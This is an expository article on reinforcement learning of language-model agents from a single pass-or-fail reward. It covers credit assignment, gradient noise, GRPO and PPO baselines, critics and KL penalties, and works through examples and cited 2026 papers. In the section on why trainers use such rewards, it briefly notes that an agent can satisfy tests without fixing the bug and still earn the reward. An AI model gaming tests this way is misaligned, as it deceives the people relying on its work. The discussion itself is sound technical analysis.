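# Reinforcement learning on long tasks with a single pass-or-fail reward: noisy credit, high gradient variance and slow learning

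## The setting: long tasks judged once, pass or fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making actions followed by high scores more likely. On many long tasks, the program receives only one score, after its last action, and that score has only two possible values. For example, a coding agent is a language model that might be given a bug report and a repository of code. It reads files, runs a script, edits three lines, reverts one of them, and after 60 turns declares the job finished. A set of tests it has never seen then runs once, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training has to use that one number to adjust the agent's behaviour at all 60 turns, though perhaps only four of them affected the result.

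An episode (also called a trajectory or rollout) is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the final reward. A reward given only at the end is an outcome reward. The horizon is the number of actions in an episode, which depends on what counts as an action. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) counts every token, a word or fragment of a word that the model generates. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts tokens when a model writes a single answer and turns when it works with tools. Zhang reports that a single answer runs from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to more than 30,000 for competition problems, while agents take from 10 to over 100 turns but routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in total. In robotics and games, the unit is usually the environment step, one update of the simulation.

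The policy, here a neural network, gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The agent draws its actions from these probabilities, so two attempts at the same task can go quite differently. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions, and it is zero when the policy always chooses the same action in a given situation.

### From one result to an update

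With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is simply the chance of success. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the network's parameters so that this chance rises fastest. Computing it exactly would take every episode the policy could produce, so training estimates it from a sample. The basic estimate from one episode is

g = (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

- R is the outcome reward, 1 or 0.
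- b is the baseline, a reference value such as the average success rate on the task.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to aₜ, the action it took at step t, in the situation sₜ.
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes this action more likely next time.
- Σₜ adds these changes up over all the steps of the episode.

The factor (R − b) is outside the sum, so it is the same for every action in the episode. It is positive after a success, which makes every action taken more likely, and negative after a failure, which makes them all less likely.

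*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a decision problem with two options at each step, in which the first action alone determines the outcome. Suppose there are three steps, the options are left and right, and the policy picks each with probability one half. Going left at the first step always leads to success, and going right always leads to failure. Half of all episodes therefore succeed, so b = 0.5.

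Suppose the agent goes left, right, right and succeeds, with R − b = 0.5. If each step has its own parameter, the log-odds of going left, then ∇ log π is 0.5 for a left and −0.5 for a right, and each parameter moves by 0.25 in favour of the action the agent took. The second and third actions had no effect on the outcome, but they are reinforced as much as the first.

Over many episodes, the useless pushes cancel. A right turn at the second step occurs as often in failures as in successes, so its average push is zero. The first parameter moves 0.25 towards left in every episode, including failures, because failures begin with a right turn and the negative factor pushes away from it. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average even though it is wrong in almost any single episode.

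The noise scale is a standard measure of the error in a gradient estimated from one episode. It is the variance of that estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient, and it is roughly the number of episodes a batch needs before signal equals noise. In the three-step problem it is 2, because each of the two useless steps adds as much variance as the squared signal. With 60 steps it would be 59. The signal-to-noise ratio for a single episode is the inverse square root of the noise scale, or the length of the average gradient divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. In the three-step problem it is about 0.7.

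The baseline is meant to reduce this noise. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, because probabilities sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and ∇ log π averages to zero. In the example, setting b to 0 means that failures produce no update and successes produce one twice as large, and the noise scale rises from 2 to 5. The baseline can also differ from step to step. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves that it introduces no bias as long as it depends only on the situation and on what came before the action.

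Subtracting the baseline leaves the advantage, which is how much better an action or an episode did than the baseline. The advantage sets the sign and size of the update. R − b is a crude advantage for the whole episode. The true advantage of a single action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before, and Schulman and colleagues note that using it would give almost the lowest possible variance. In the example, the true advantage is 0.5 for the first left turn and 0 for everything later, and using it removes the noise. Nobody knows the true advantages in a real task, so the algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they estimate them.

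### PPO and GRPO

One way to estimate them is to train a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward from the current situation. If the critic puts the coding agent's chance of passing at 0.3 before the agent opens a certain file and at 0.7 afterwards, the rise of 0.4 estimates how much opening the file helped. This estimate is available long before the tests run.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best-known method that usually works with a critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to take several update steps on the same batch of episodes. These repeated updates can move the policy too far based on old data, so PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The paper tested this limit on seven simulated robotics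 tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with the limit averaged 0.82, while the version without any limit averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

PPO's advantage estimate has a setting called λ, between 0 and 1, which controls how much weight goes to the critic's predictions and how much to the final result. Write V(sₜ) for the critic's prediction at step t and δₜ for the change in prediction across one action, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). At the last step the actual reward takes the place of the next prediction. Leaving out discounting, which shrinks delayed rewards, the estimate is

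Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V(sₜ), the actual result minus the forecast. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, however bad the critic is. At λ = 0, only δₜ is left, so the estimate for every action except the last depends entirely on the critic. It is much less noisy, but wrong wherever the critic is wrong. The formula is older, but Schulman and colleagues analyzed it more generally and named it generalized advantage estimation. They consider bias worse than variance because more episodes reduce variance, whereas bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

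Long episodes require a more careful choice of λ. With λ = 0.95, the estimate for the first of 60 actions gives the real outcome a weight of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If the actions are tens of thousands of tokens, the weight is almost zero. Wei and colleagues avoid this by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the horizon. For long episodes, this keeps the outcome's weight at the first step near 51% when α is 1.5 and near 14% when α is 0.5.

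Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons. A critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, which costs memory and computation, and when only the last token receives a score it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

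Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt then receives this same advantage. If two attempts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, it gets about +2.6. The division thus gives rare successes a bigger push, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

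GRPO spread quickly. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with it, although strong results have since been reported for newer methods with critics. On long tasks, it is less clear that GRPO saves compute by dropping the critic, since running a group of attempts also takes a lot of compute. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent that works at a computer's command line, points out that GRPO needs repeated long attempts at one task to calculate its baseline, while PPO can use the same compute on different tasks.

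### Three difficulties under one name

People often blame "sparse reward" for how slow this kind of training is. The term covers three separate problems, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The agent may never succeed. If it passes a task once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains no success 85% of the time. All the rewards and advantages are then 0, so GRPO learns nothing from 16 long episodes. (It also learns nothing when all 16 pass.) A critic does not help, because a critic that has seen only failures learns to predict 0 everywhere. Schemes for dividing up the credit for a success do not help either, since there is no success. An easier version of the task, a better starting model, a wider search, or some reward for partial progress can help.

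Even when successes are regular, the gradient estimate may be too noisy to be of much use. Updates are right on average, but any single update is mostly chance. Using more episodes per update fixes this, but the compute required grows with episode length.

The final result also does not show which actions caused it, and working that out is called credit assignment. If the coding agent makes one bad edit early on and no mistakes afterwards, the attempt can still fail, and GRPO then gives the good actions the same negative advantage as the bad one, as Zhang points out.

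Difficulty assigning credit often causes noise, so the two are easy to confuse. In the left-right example, all of the noise came from crediting steps that did not matter, and knowing the true advantages removed it. But a task with a single action and an unreliable test also has a noisy gradient, even though it is clear which action to credit. The useless right turns in the example received spurious credit, which is a rise in an action's probability that comes from its presence in successful episodes and not from any effect on success. Spurious credit cancels on average, but much of it can remain when an agent has seen only a handful of successes, and this can affect what the policy ends up doing.

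Credit assignment is a much older problem than language models. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. He was considering a game-playing program, which makes a long series of moves and then wins or loses. Psychologists had encountered a similar problem in the 1940s and called it the distal reward problem.

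Richard Sutton took up the question in his 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. One learning system he studied there already had the two parts of a modern critic method. One part held the decision rule, and the other learned to turn a signal that only reported failure into an evaluation of each moment. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) set out a general procedure that assigns credit by the difference between successive predictions, whereas earlier methods compared each prediction with the final outcome. The δ terms in PPO's advantage estimate are differences of this kind.

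### Why trainers use pass-or-fail rewards all the same

Pass-or-fail rewards are attractive mainly because a computer can assign them in moments, without human judges, by running a test suite or comparing a final answer with the correct one. According to Zhang, the breakthrough behind DeepSeek-R1 and similar models was the discovery that such rewards could elicit long reasoning without a learned judge. Scoring the intermediate steps takes far more work. One method in Zhang's survey labels a single step of a mathematical solution by having the model finish the solution several times from that point and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

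Pass-or-fail rewards also appear harder to game than partial scores. If training adds up a score for each step, a model can raise its total by writing safe-looking steps that don't help reach a correct answer. Zhang reports this argument from the work behind PURE, a method that judges a solution by its worst remaining step instead of by the sum. Under an outcome reward, padding a failed answer doesn't help, because a long and plausible failure gets the same 0 as a blank page. This argument concerns summed step scores and is not a general comparison of the two kinds of reward. An agent can still game a pass-or-fail reward by satisfying the tests without fixing the bug. It then gets a 1, and training makes every action in that episode more likely.

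## Theory: how gradient noise grows with the length of the task

Longer tasks are harder to learn from a single final reward for two reasons. First, a longer episode contains more actions that had no effect on the result, and each one adds noise to the update, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the length. Second, if the task allows no mistakes, a longer version succeeds less often, and the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length.

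### Actions that do not matter

The left-right problem extends to a coin-flip task with H choices. At each choice the policy picks either option with probability one half, and only one of the choices decides whether the episode succeeds. Half of all episodes succeed however large H is, so the baseline is 1/2 and every parameter again moves up or down by exactly 1/4.

The decisive parameter always moves 1/4 towards the correct choice. Each of the other H − 1 parameters moves by +1/4 or −1/4 at random, which gives it an average of 0 and a variance of 1/16. The average gradient has a squared length of (1/4)² = 1/16, and therefore

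noise scale = ((H − 1) × 1/16) / (1/16) = H − 1

With 200 choices, it takes 199 episodes for the signal to equal the noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the build-up of noise to a random walk, whose variance grows with every step although its average position stays the same.

Wei and colleagues derive an approximation for how closely the estimated gradient matches the direction of the true gradient. For an unbiased estimate with noise scale ν, averaged over B episodes, the cosine of the angle between the two is about 1/√(1 + ν/B). A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. With 200 choices and 199 episodes, the cosine is 0.71, or 45 degrees. With 16 episodes it is 0.27, so most of the update is perpendicular to the true gradient.

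Sideways movement doesn't slow learning if each choice has its own parameter and the updates are small. After 16 episodes the decisive parameter has been pushed a total of 4, while a typical useless one has drifted by about 1, and the agent learns the decisive choice as fast with 200 choices as with three. But trainers usually limit the size of an update, and with a cosine of 0.27 only 27% of its length goes in the useful direction. A real agent's choices also share one network, so a random push on one choice can disturb the others, including the decisive one.

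The number of episodes needed depends on how much risk the trainer accepts. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, worked out how to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that an update doesn't make the policy worse. The batch size that gives the largest guaranteed improvement per episode is about 4/δ times the noise scale. At δ = 10%, this is 40 times the noise scale, or about 8,000 episodes for a single update on the 200-choice task. This figure is cautious because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for any distribution of errors. Under the same rule, the batch must grow as the gradient shrinks, which usually happens as the policy approaches its best.

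### When every step has to be right

In a no-mistakes task with n steps, the policy gets each step right with probability p, and the episode succeeds only if all n are right, so the success rate is S = pⁿ. Each step again has its own parameter, the log-odds of the right action, so ∇ log π is 1 − p after a right action and −p after a wrong one.

The calculation is simplest without a baseline. A failure then produces no update. In a success every action was right, so every parameter moves by 1 − p. The movement of any one parameter is therefore 1 − p with probability S and 0 otherwise. Its average is S(1 − p), its standard deviation is (1 − p)√(S(1 − S)), and dividing one by the other gives

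signal-to-noise ratio = √(S/(1 − S)) = √(pⁿ/(1 − pⁿ))

All the parameters move together, so the ratio for the whole gradient is the same. The number of episodes for a ratio of 1 is (1 − S)/S. At p = 0.9:

| Steps | Success rate | Episodes for signal to equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | about 2 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 193 |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 37,600 |

Every action in a successful episode was right and necessary here, so no action gets undeserved credit, and all of the noise comes from how rarely the policy succeeds. On long tasks, every 6.6 extra steps double the number of episodes needed. That number is also very sensitive to p. If the policy gets each step right 99% of the time instead of 90%, it passes the 100-step task in 37% of its attempts, and two episodes are enough.

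*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a policy whose steps can share parameters. For a task divided into n subproblems, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from a single outcome reward is Θ(p^(n/2)), meaning that for large n it stays between two fixed multiples of p^(n/2). The formula for the no-mistakes task scales the same way, because 1 − pⁿ is close to 1 when n is large.

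The theorem assumes that:

- the agent makes one attempt at each subproblem, in a fixed order;
- it gets each one right with the same probability p, which does not depend on n;
- whether it gets one right, and the gradient term ∇ log π for that attempt, are independent of what happens on the others;
- the average size of the gradient terms, and how strongly they go with getting a subproblem right, are the same for every subproblem and do not change with n;
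- there is no baseline.

The proof uses the gradient's component along one fixed direction. The mean of this component is proportional to n·pⁿ and its variance to n²·pⁿ. Dividing the variance by the squared mean cancels the factors of n and leaves a ratio proportional to p⁻ⁿ.

Independence and a constant p are the assumptions least likely to hold for a real agent. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, so p must mean the chance that a step is right in the end. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.99 on half of the tasks and 0.8 on the other half. At 100 steps, the agent passes about 18% of attempts overall, while a constant p of 0.895, the average of the two, would give 0.0015%. Success rates on a mixed set of tasks can therefore fall much more slowly than the theorem suggests, although the hard half gives practically no signal.

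The theorem also covers rewards for partial progress. If the final reward is the fraction of subproblems solved, and their outcomes aren't too strongly correlated, the ratio falls only as 1/√n. The noise scale then grows in proportion to n, as in the coin-flip task, because each turn still receives credit for what happened in all the others. If each turn is rewarded only for its own subproblem, the ratio grows as √n when the subproblems are independent, and stays constant when each depends on all the earlier ones.

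Leaving out the baseline matters more for these partial rewards than for the pass-or-fail reward. If the subproblems are independent, subtracting the average fraction solved would keep the ratio constant as n grows, at least along the direction used in the proof. The theorem, which uses no baseline, has the ratio falling as 1/√n along that direction. The advantage of rewarding each turn separately would still grow with n, but more slowly than the theorem implies. Fu and colleagues also trained models with all three rewards, and those runs belong with the other experiments on task length.

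### General bounds on the variance

A simple argument limits how fast the variance can grow on any task with one bounded reward. Suppose the average squared length of the gradient term ∇ log π is at most C at every step. Whatever happened earlier in the episode, the next gradient term averages to zero, so the terms from different steps are uncorrelated. The average squared length of their sum is then at most C times H. Multiplying the sum by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot make it longer. Wei and colleagues state the result, where V is the variance of a one-episode estimate and ‖g‖ is the length of the average gradient:

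V ≤ CH and noise scale ≤ CH/‖g‖² − 1

The variance is thus O(H), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. When rewards accumulate over the episode, the standard bound is O(H³). If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the total can reach H, which contributes H² when squared, and the sum of the gradient terms contributes another H. The extra factor of H² comes from the units of reward. Dividing every reward by H would limit the total to 1 and reduce the bound to O(H), but the noise scale would stay the same because signal and noise would shrink by the same factor.

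Some older bounds are looser. In *Ranking Policy Gradient*, Lin and Zhou (2019) bound the variance of each component of the gradient by O(T²C²R²), where T is the number of steps, R is the largest possible total reward and C is the largest possible component of a gradient term. With R = 1, this bound grows with the square of the task length. It allows for all the gradient terms pointing the same way, while the O(H) bound relies on their tendency to cancel.

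For a language model, H can be in the tens of thousands if every token counts as an action, but most of those tokens add little noise. Li and colleagues use the model's output probabilities to estimate the squared length of a token's gradient term as 1 − 2π + Σπ². Here π is the probability of the chosen token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, this estimate averages 0.5. If the model is 99% sure of one of them, the average is about 0.02, roughly one twenty-fifth as large. The number of uncertain choices is therefore a better guide to noise than the number of tokens. In Li and colleagues' training data, longer answers to the same problem had smaller estimated gradients than shorter ones.

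The bound on the noise scale also assumes that ‖g‖ does not shrink as the task gets longer. This holds for the coin-flip task, where the average gradient is 1/4 at any length, but not for the no-mistakes task. On that task, going from 10 steps to 100 at p = 0.9 reduces the squared length of the average gradient by a factor of about 17 million. The variance also falls, by a factor of about 850, because most episodes now produce no update. "High variance" is therefore a slightly misleading description of the problem on this task, since the variance falls but the squared length of the average gradient falls much faster.

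The average gradient can grow with the horizon, as ‖g‖² did in the simulated control tasks that Wei and colleagues measured. Those tasks, however, have a graded reward based on average performance over the episode, so an agent can make a mistake and still earn part of the reward.

### Groups in which every attempt gets the same result

A GRPO group teaches nothing when all its attempts succeed or all fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability S, all G of them agree with probability

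S^G + (1 − S)^G

For G = 16, the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward is 85% at S = 1%, as in the earlier example, and also at S = 99%. It is much lower in between, and at S = 50% it is only about one group in 33,000. On the no-mistakes task with p = 0.9, this share is 0.1% at 10 steps, 92% at 50 steps and 99.96% at 100.

An average success rate over many tasks can hide the problem. A model that passes half of its attempts on a training set may nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail the others. If its success rates on these two kinds of task are 99% and 1%, then 85% of the groups provide no learning signal.

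Larger groups are less likely to consist entirely of attempts with the same reward. At S = 1%, a group of 64 has no success 53% of the time. But generating it takes as much compute as generating four groups of 16, which together are just as likely to contain at least one success. Group size changes how the algorithm uses a success but doesn't make successes more frequent. Training systems often discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, which keeps them from diluting the batch but doesn't recover the compute spent generating them.

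### What a baseline removes

A baseline reduces the noise from irrelevant actions most on tasks that the agent usually passes. The variance that an irrelevant action adds is proportional to the average of (R − b)², which is S with no baseline and S(1 − S) when the baseline is the success rate S. Subtracting the success rate therefore cuts this variance by 90% when the agent passes 90% of the time, by 50% when it passes half the time, and by only 1% when it passes 1% of the time. On the coin-flip task with 200 choices, this baseline lowers the noise scale from 399 to 199.

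On the no-mistakes task, the same baseline increases the noise, raising the noise scale from 1.9 to 8.9 at p = 0.9 and 10 steps. This happens because right and wrong actions have gradient terms of very different sizes, 0.1 and −0.9. Without a baseline, the large terms from wrong actions are multiplied by 0, because an episode with a wrong action always fails. With a baseline of 0.35, these large, infrequent terms enter the update. They correctly push the policy away from wrong actions, but they vary so much from episode to episode that the added noise outweighs their benefit.

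A well-known formula gives the best single baseline for a task. Li and colleagues call it the optimal global baseline:

b* = average of (R × E) / average of E

Here E, which they call the energy of an episode, is the squared length of its summed gradient terms. High-energy episodes contribute more variance, so the baseline should be closest to their rewards. On the 10-step task, failures have much more energy than successes, and the best baseline is 0.04 instead of 0.35, but it only reduces the noise scale from 1.9 to 1.8. A single baseline does little to reduce the noise caused by rare successes. At 50 steps, the noise scale is 193 with no baseline, 200 with the success rate as the baseline and 193 with the best baseline.

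### The optimal token baseline

Li and colleagues go further and give each position in the text its own baseline. They add up the estimated energy of an attempt's tokens from the beginning to token t and call the total Wₜ. The baseline at token t is then the average reward of the group, weighted by Wₜ:

bₜ = Σᵢ Rᵢ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Suppose a group has one success and one failure, and by token 100 the success has accumulated an energy of 10 and the failure 30. The baseline at that token is 10/40 = 0.25, so the success gets an advantage of 0.75 and the failure −0.25. If both have reached 80 by token 1,000, the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The calculation uses only probabilities the model has already produced, so it needs no critic and almost no extra computation.

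The method adjusts the size of the update at each token according to how uncertain the model has been up to that point, but it does not identify which actions mattered. The baseline is an average of zeros and ones, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Every token therefore still has a positive advantage if the attempt succeeded and a negative one if it failed, whether or not that token affected the result.

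The claim that the baseline is optimal also depends on several approximations. The exact best baseline involves products of gradient terms from different tokens, which take too much compute for a large model. Li and colleagues replace these products by assuming that the gradient terms within an attempt tend to point the same way. This cannot be true over all episodes, because terms from different steps are uncorrelated on average, but it might hold among successes or among failures taken separately. They also assume that attempts at the same problem have similar remaining energy. Even with these assumptions, the derivation leads to a mixture of the weighted average and the plain group average, and the practical method keeps only the weighted part.

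The case for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models, a family of open language models, to solve mathematics problems either in a single answer or over up to five turns of running Python code. With GRPO and other group baselines, training went well for hundreds of steps until the gradient surged and performance collapsed. Training with the token baseline did not collapse. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best score reached during training rose from 31.4% with GRPO to 37.3% for single answers, and from 27.6% to 41.5% with Python. Groups of 4 did about as well as groups of 32 and used roughly two thirds fewer tokens.

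It is less clear how much of this comes from the separate baseline at each token. On the 2025 AIME with single answers, the global baseline scored 30.1% and the token baseline 30.3%. The gap was wider on most of the other tests, and training with the global baseline eventually collapsed.

### What a critic removes

A critic can remove more noise than any baseline that is fixed for the whole task, because its prediction changes with the situation. On the coin-flip task, a perfect critic would give the true advantages, which remove all the noise, as they did in the left-right problem.

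On the no-mistakes task, even a perfect critic helps only with the early steps. With p = 0.9 and one-step advantages from the critic's predictions (λ = 0), the noise scale for step i is 7.3/0.9^i − 1. For the first step this is about 7, however long the task is, because the critic's prediction shows immediately whether the action was right. For the fiftieth step it is about 1,400, because the agent reaches that step without an earlier mistake in fewer than 1% of its episodes, and the other episodes contain no information about it.

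For the last step of a 50-step task, the 1,400 with a critic is worse than the 193 without one. The factor of 7.3 comes from the difference in size between the gradient terms of right and wrong actions, which was also a problem for the ordinary baseline. Li and colleagues show that a critic's prediction is the best possible baseline only if the gradient terms from different steps do not interact and the size of the gradient term in any given situation does not depend on the agent's action. The no-mistakes task violates the second condition when p is far from one half.

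Real critics have a more basic difficulty, since they learn from the same episodes as the policy. On the 100-step task, a right first action raises the chance of success from 0.0027% to 0.0030%, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. A critic would have to learn this difference from data in which about one episode in 37,600 succeeds. It can spread the information in a success over the steps more accurately, but it cannot produce successes that the policy has not reached. It also cannot predict randomness that comes after the last action, such as a test that sometimes fails correct code, so that noise remains in the final step's advantage.

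An inaccurate critic also biases the gradient estimate, and larger batches don't correct this bias. Wei and colleagues extend their approximation to this case. If the average estimate has a cosine of c with the true gradient, a batch of B episodes has an expected cosine of about c/√(1 + ν/B), which can never exceed c.

Suppose an imperfect critic has c = 0.8 and reduces the noise scale from 199 to 20, while a method without a critic has c = 1 and a noise scale of 199. With 16 episodes per update, the expected cosine is 0.53 with the critic and 0.27 without it. With 1,024 episodes, it is 0.79 with the critic and 0.92 without it. The two methods perform equally by this measure at about 300 episodes. If a longer task raises the noise scale of the critic-free method more than it damages the critic, that point moves towards larger batches.

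## Theory: why the trained policy keeps choosing at random

A policy trained on a pass-or-fail reward can keep choosing at random, mainly where the choice has little or no effect on the result. But the reward doesn't preserve this randomness, and language models usually lose most of it early in training. Even a policy that is nearly certain of every action can pass a long task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

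### Choices that do not affect the result

An agent that has learned to start the left-right problem with a left can keep choosing at random at the second and third steps and still get the highest possible reward. Always going left, left, right is just as good. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a general proof that, without extra terms in the objective, every distribution over correct answers is optimal. Putting all the probability on one answer is only one of these optima, although the paper presents the proof as showing that it is the optimum. Since a random policy and a deterministic one can earn the same reward, which one appears depends on the path that training takes.

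Once every attempt succeeds, R − b is 0 in every episode, so learning stops and any remaining randomness stays. How much remains depends on the noise in the earlier updates. In the left-right problem, each episode raises the decisive log-odds by S(1 − S) on average. The updates to a useless choice's log-odds average zero, with a variance of about a quarter of S(1 − S) while the choice is still close to 50:50. The decisive log-odds must rise from 0 to 4.6 to reach a success rate of 99%. By then, a useless choice's log-odds have accumulated a variance of about a quarter of 4.6, or a little over 1.

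With one episode per update and a step size of 1, the log-odds of a useless choice therefore typically end up about 1 away from zero, so the policy picks one side, which is arbitrary, 73% of the time. Larger batches keep the choice closer to random. Averaging 16 episodes per update reduces the drift to about 0.27, and the policy then picks the favored side 57% of the time.

If the success rate stalls well below 100%, the noise continues and the drift can go on until the choice is practically fixed. The random pushes get smaller as a choice becomes more certain, so a policy that has wandered to 99% takes a long time to wander back. (Lucky early successes can fix a choice in a similar way.)

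### Why the likelier of two successes gains faster

When successes and failures compete within the same choice, a policy can lose its variety even without any noise. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the average change in an option's logit, the score from which the softmax function computes its probability. For a single choice with a pass-or-fail reward, and with the success rate as the baseline, their formula reduces to

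Δz(v) = η π(v) (R(v) − S)

where η is the step size, π(v) is the current probability of option v and R(v) is 1 if that option succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Suppose options A and B succeed, option C fails, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The success rate is 60%, so the average update raises A's logit by 0.16η and B's by 0.08η. A gains more only because the policy samples it more often. If training follows the average updates exactly, the ratio of A to B grows from 2:1 to about 4:1 when the success rate reaches 95%, and to about 8:1 at 99%. If A and B start with equal probabilities, the average updates keep them equal, but any imbalance that arises by chance then grows.

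*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the objective of maximizing expected reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, the update rule is a more accurate explanation, because A and B give the same expected reward. An update without the factor π(v) would raise both logits equally and keep the ratio at 2:1. As a remedy, the paper divides the reward by the probability of the outcome. This trains the policy toward probabilities proportional to reward, so equal successes become equally likely.

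Yao and colleagues argue that the concentration on likely options can reverse. If the dominant option sometimes fails and a rarer one is better, the rarer one gains probability whenever the policy samples it, and prolonged training can shift the policy towards it. But its average gain is also proportional to its current probability. An option that the policy picks once in 10,000 attempts will usually be missing from a batch of a few hundred episodes, and when it is missing, its own success cannot make it more likely.

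### The optimum under a penalty

Many trainers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each attempt, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the attempt is under the new policy than under the starting model, and averages this over the new policy's attempts. With a penalty of strength β, the objective is

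average reward − β × KL divergence

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the best policy. It takes the starting model's probability for each complete attempt y, multiplies it by e^(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model and Z is the rescaling constant. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the factor is e^(1/β) for every success and 1 for every failure. This multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β) but doesn't change the relative probabilities of different successes. If the starting model succeeds 1% of the time and 1/β is 5, the odds go from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, a success rate of 60%.

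*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique for any β above zero. The penalty thus breaks the tie between random and deterministic policies in favour of the starting model's randomness. In the left-right problem with 1/β = 5, the optimal policy goes left at the first step 99.3% of the time and still chooses left or right with equal probability at the other two.

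*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) extends the formula to training that rewards a set of k attempts if at least one passes. The exponent 1/β becomes (k/β)(1 − p*)^(k − 1), where p* is the success rate of the optimal policy, so the pressure to improve weakens as p* rises. With the same starting model, k = 4 and 1/β = 5, the optimal policy succeeds about 40% of the time instead of 60%. At 40%, at least one of four attempts already passes 87% of the time.

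A fixed penalty limits the success rate more severely on long tasks. The optimal policy reaches a 50% success rate when 1/β is about the logarithm of one over the starting success rate. On the no-mistakes task with p = 0.9, that logarithm is 1.05 for 10 steps and 10.5 for 100. With 1/β = 5, the optimal policy passes the 100-step task in only 0.4% of attempts.

Trainers often choose penalties far too weak for this limit to matter. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a default β of 0.005, for which the formula multiplies the odds of success by e²⁰⁰. The optimal policy is then practically certain to pass any task that the starting model ever passes. Such a weak penalty also does little to pull the policy back towards the original mix of successes. Successes that are already likely gain probability faster, which can skew that mix long before training nears the optimum.

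The optimum also preserves the mix only among complete successful attempts, so it can strongly favour one strategy over another. Suppose the starting model uses two strategies equally often, and one passes 90% of attempts while the other passes 45%. If the agent can learn to avoid the failures of both, the optimum under a weak penalty uses them in a ratio of 2:1, the ratio of their original successes. If the failures come from luck that the agent can't influence, the optimum multiplies the odds in favour of the better strategy by e^(0.45/β), which is about 9.5 at β = 0.2 and about 10^39 at β = 0.005.

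*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a penalty that averages over the starting model's attempts instead of the new policy's. If the best strategy has an average reward of 0.9, every other strategy averages at most 0.8, and β is 0.005, the paper's bound implies that the policy gives at most 5% of its probability to all the other strategies combined.

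*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the probability of wrong answers changes during training when the checker that assigns the reward makes mistakes. Without the penalty, this probability moves to 0 or 1. Any positive β stops it in between, though a very weak penalty may stop it just short of 1.

### Small effects and slow learning near certainty

Some choices stay random although they do matter, because their effects are too small to stand out from the noise. Suppose that one of two options raises the chance of success by δ compared with the other, and the policy picks it with probability q. The average push on its log-odds is q(1 − q)δ. If δ is small, almost all the variation in the result comes from elsewhere, and the variance of the push from one episode is about q(1 − q)S(1 − S). The number of episodes needed for signal to equal noise is therefore about

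S(1 − S) / (q(1 − q)δ²)

With S = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, this comes to 2,500 episodes at q = 0.5 and about 13,000 at q = 0.95. Even an update averaged over 2,500 episodes pushes a 50:50 choice in the wrong direction about 16% of the time.

Making one choice of this kind at random, instead of always taking the better option, lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. But an agent that works for 60 turns may make dozens of such choices, and if their effects add up, making 30 of them at random lowers the success rate by 30 points.

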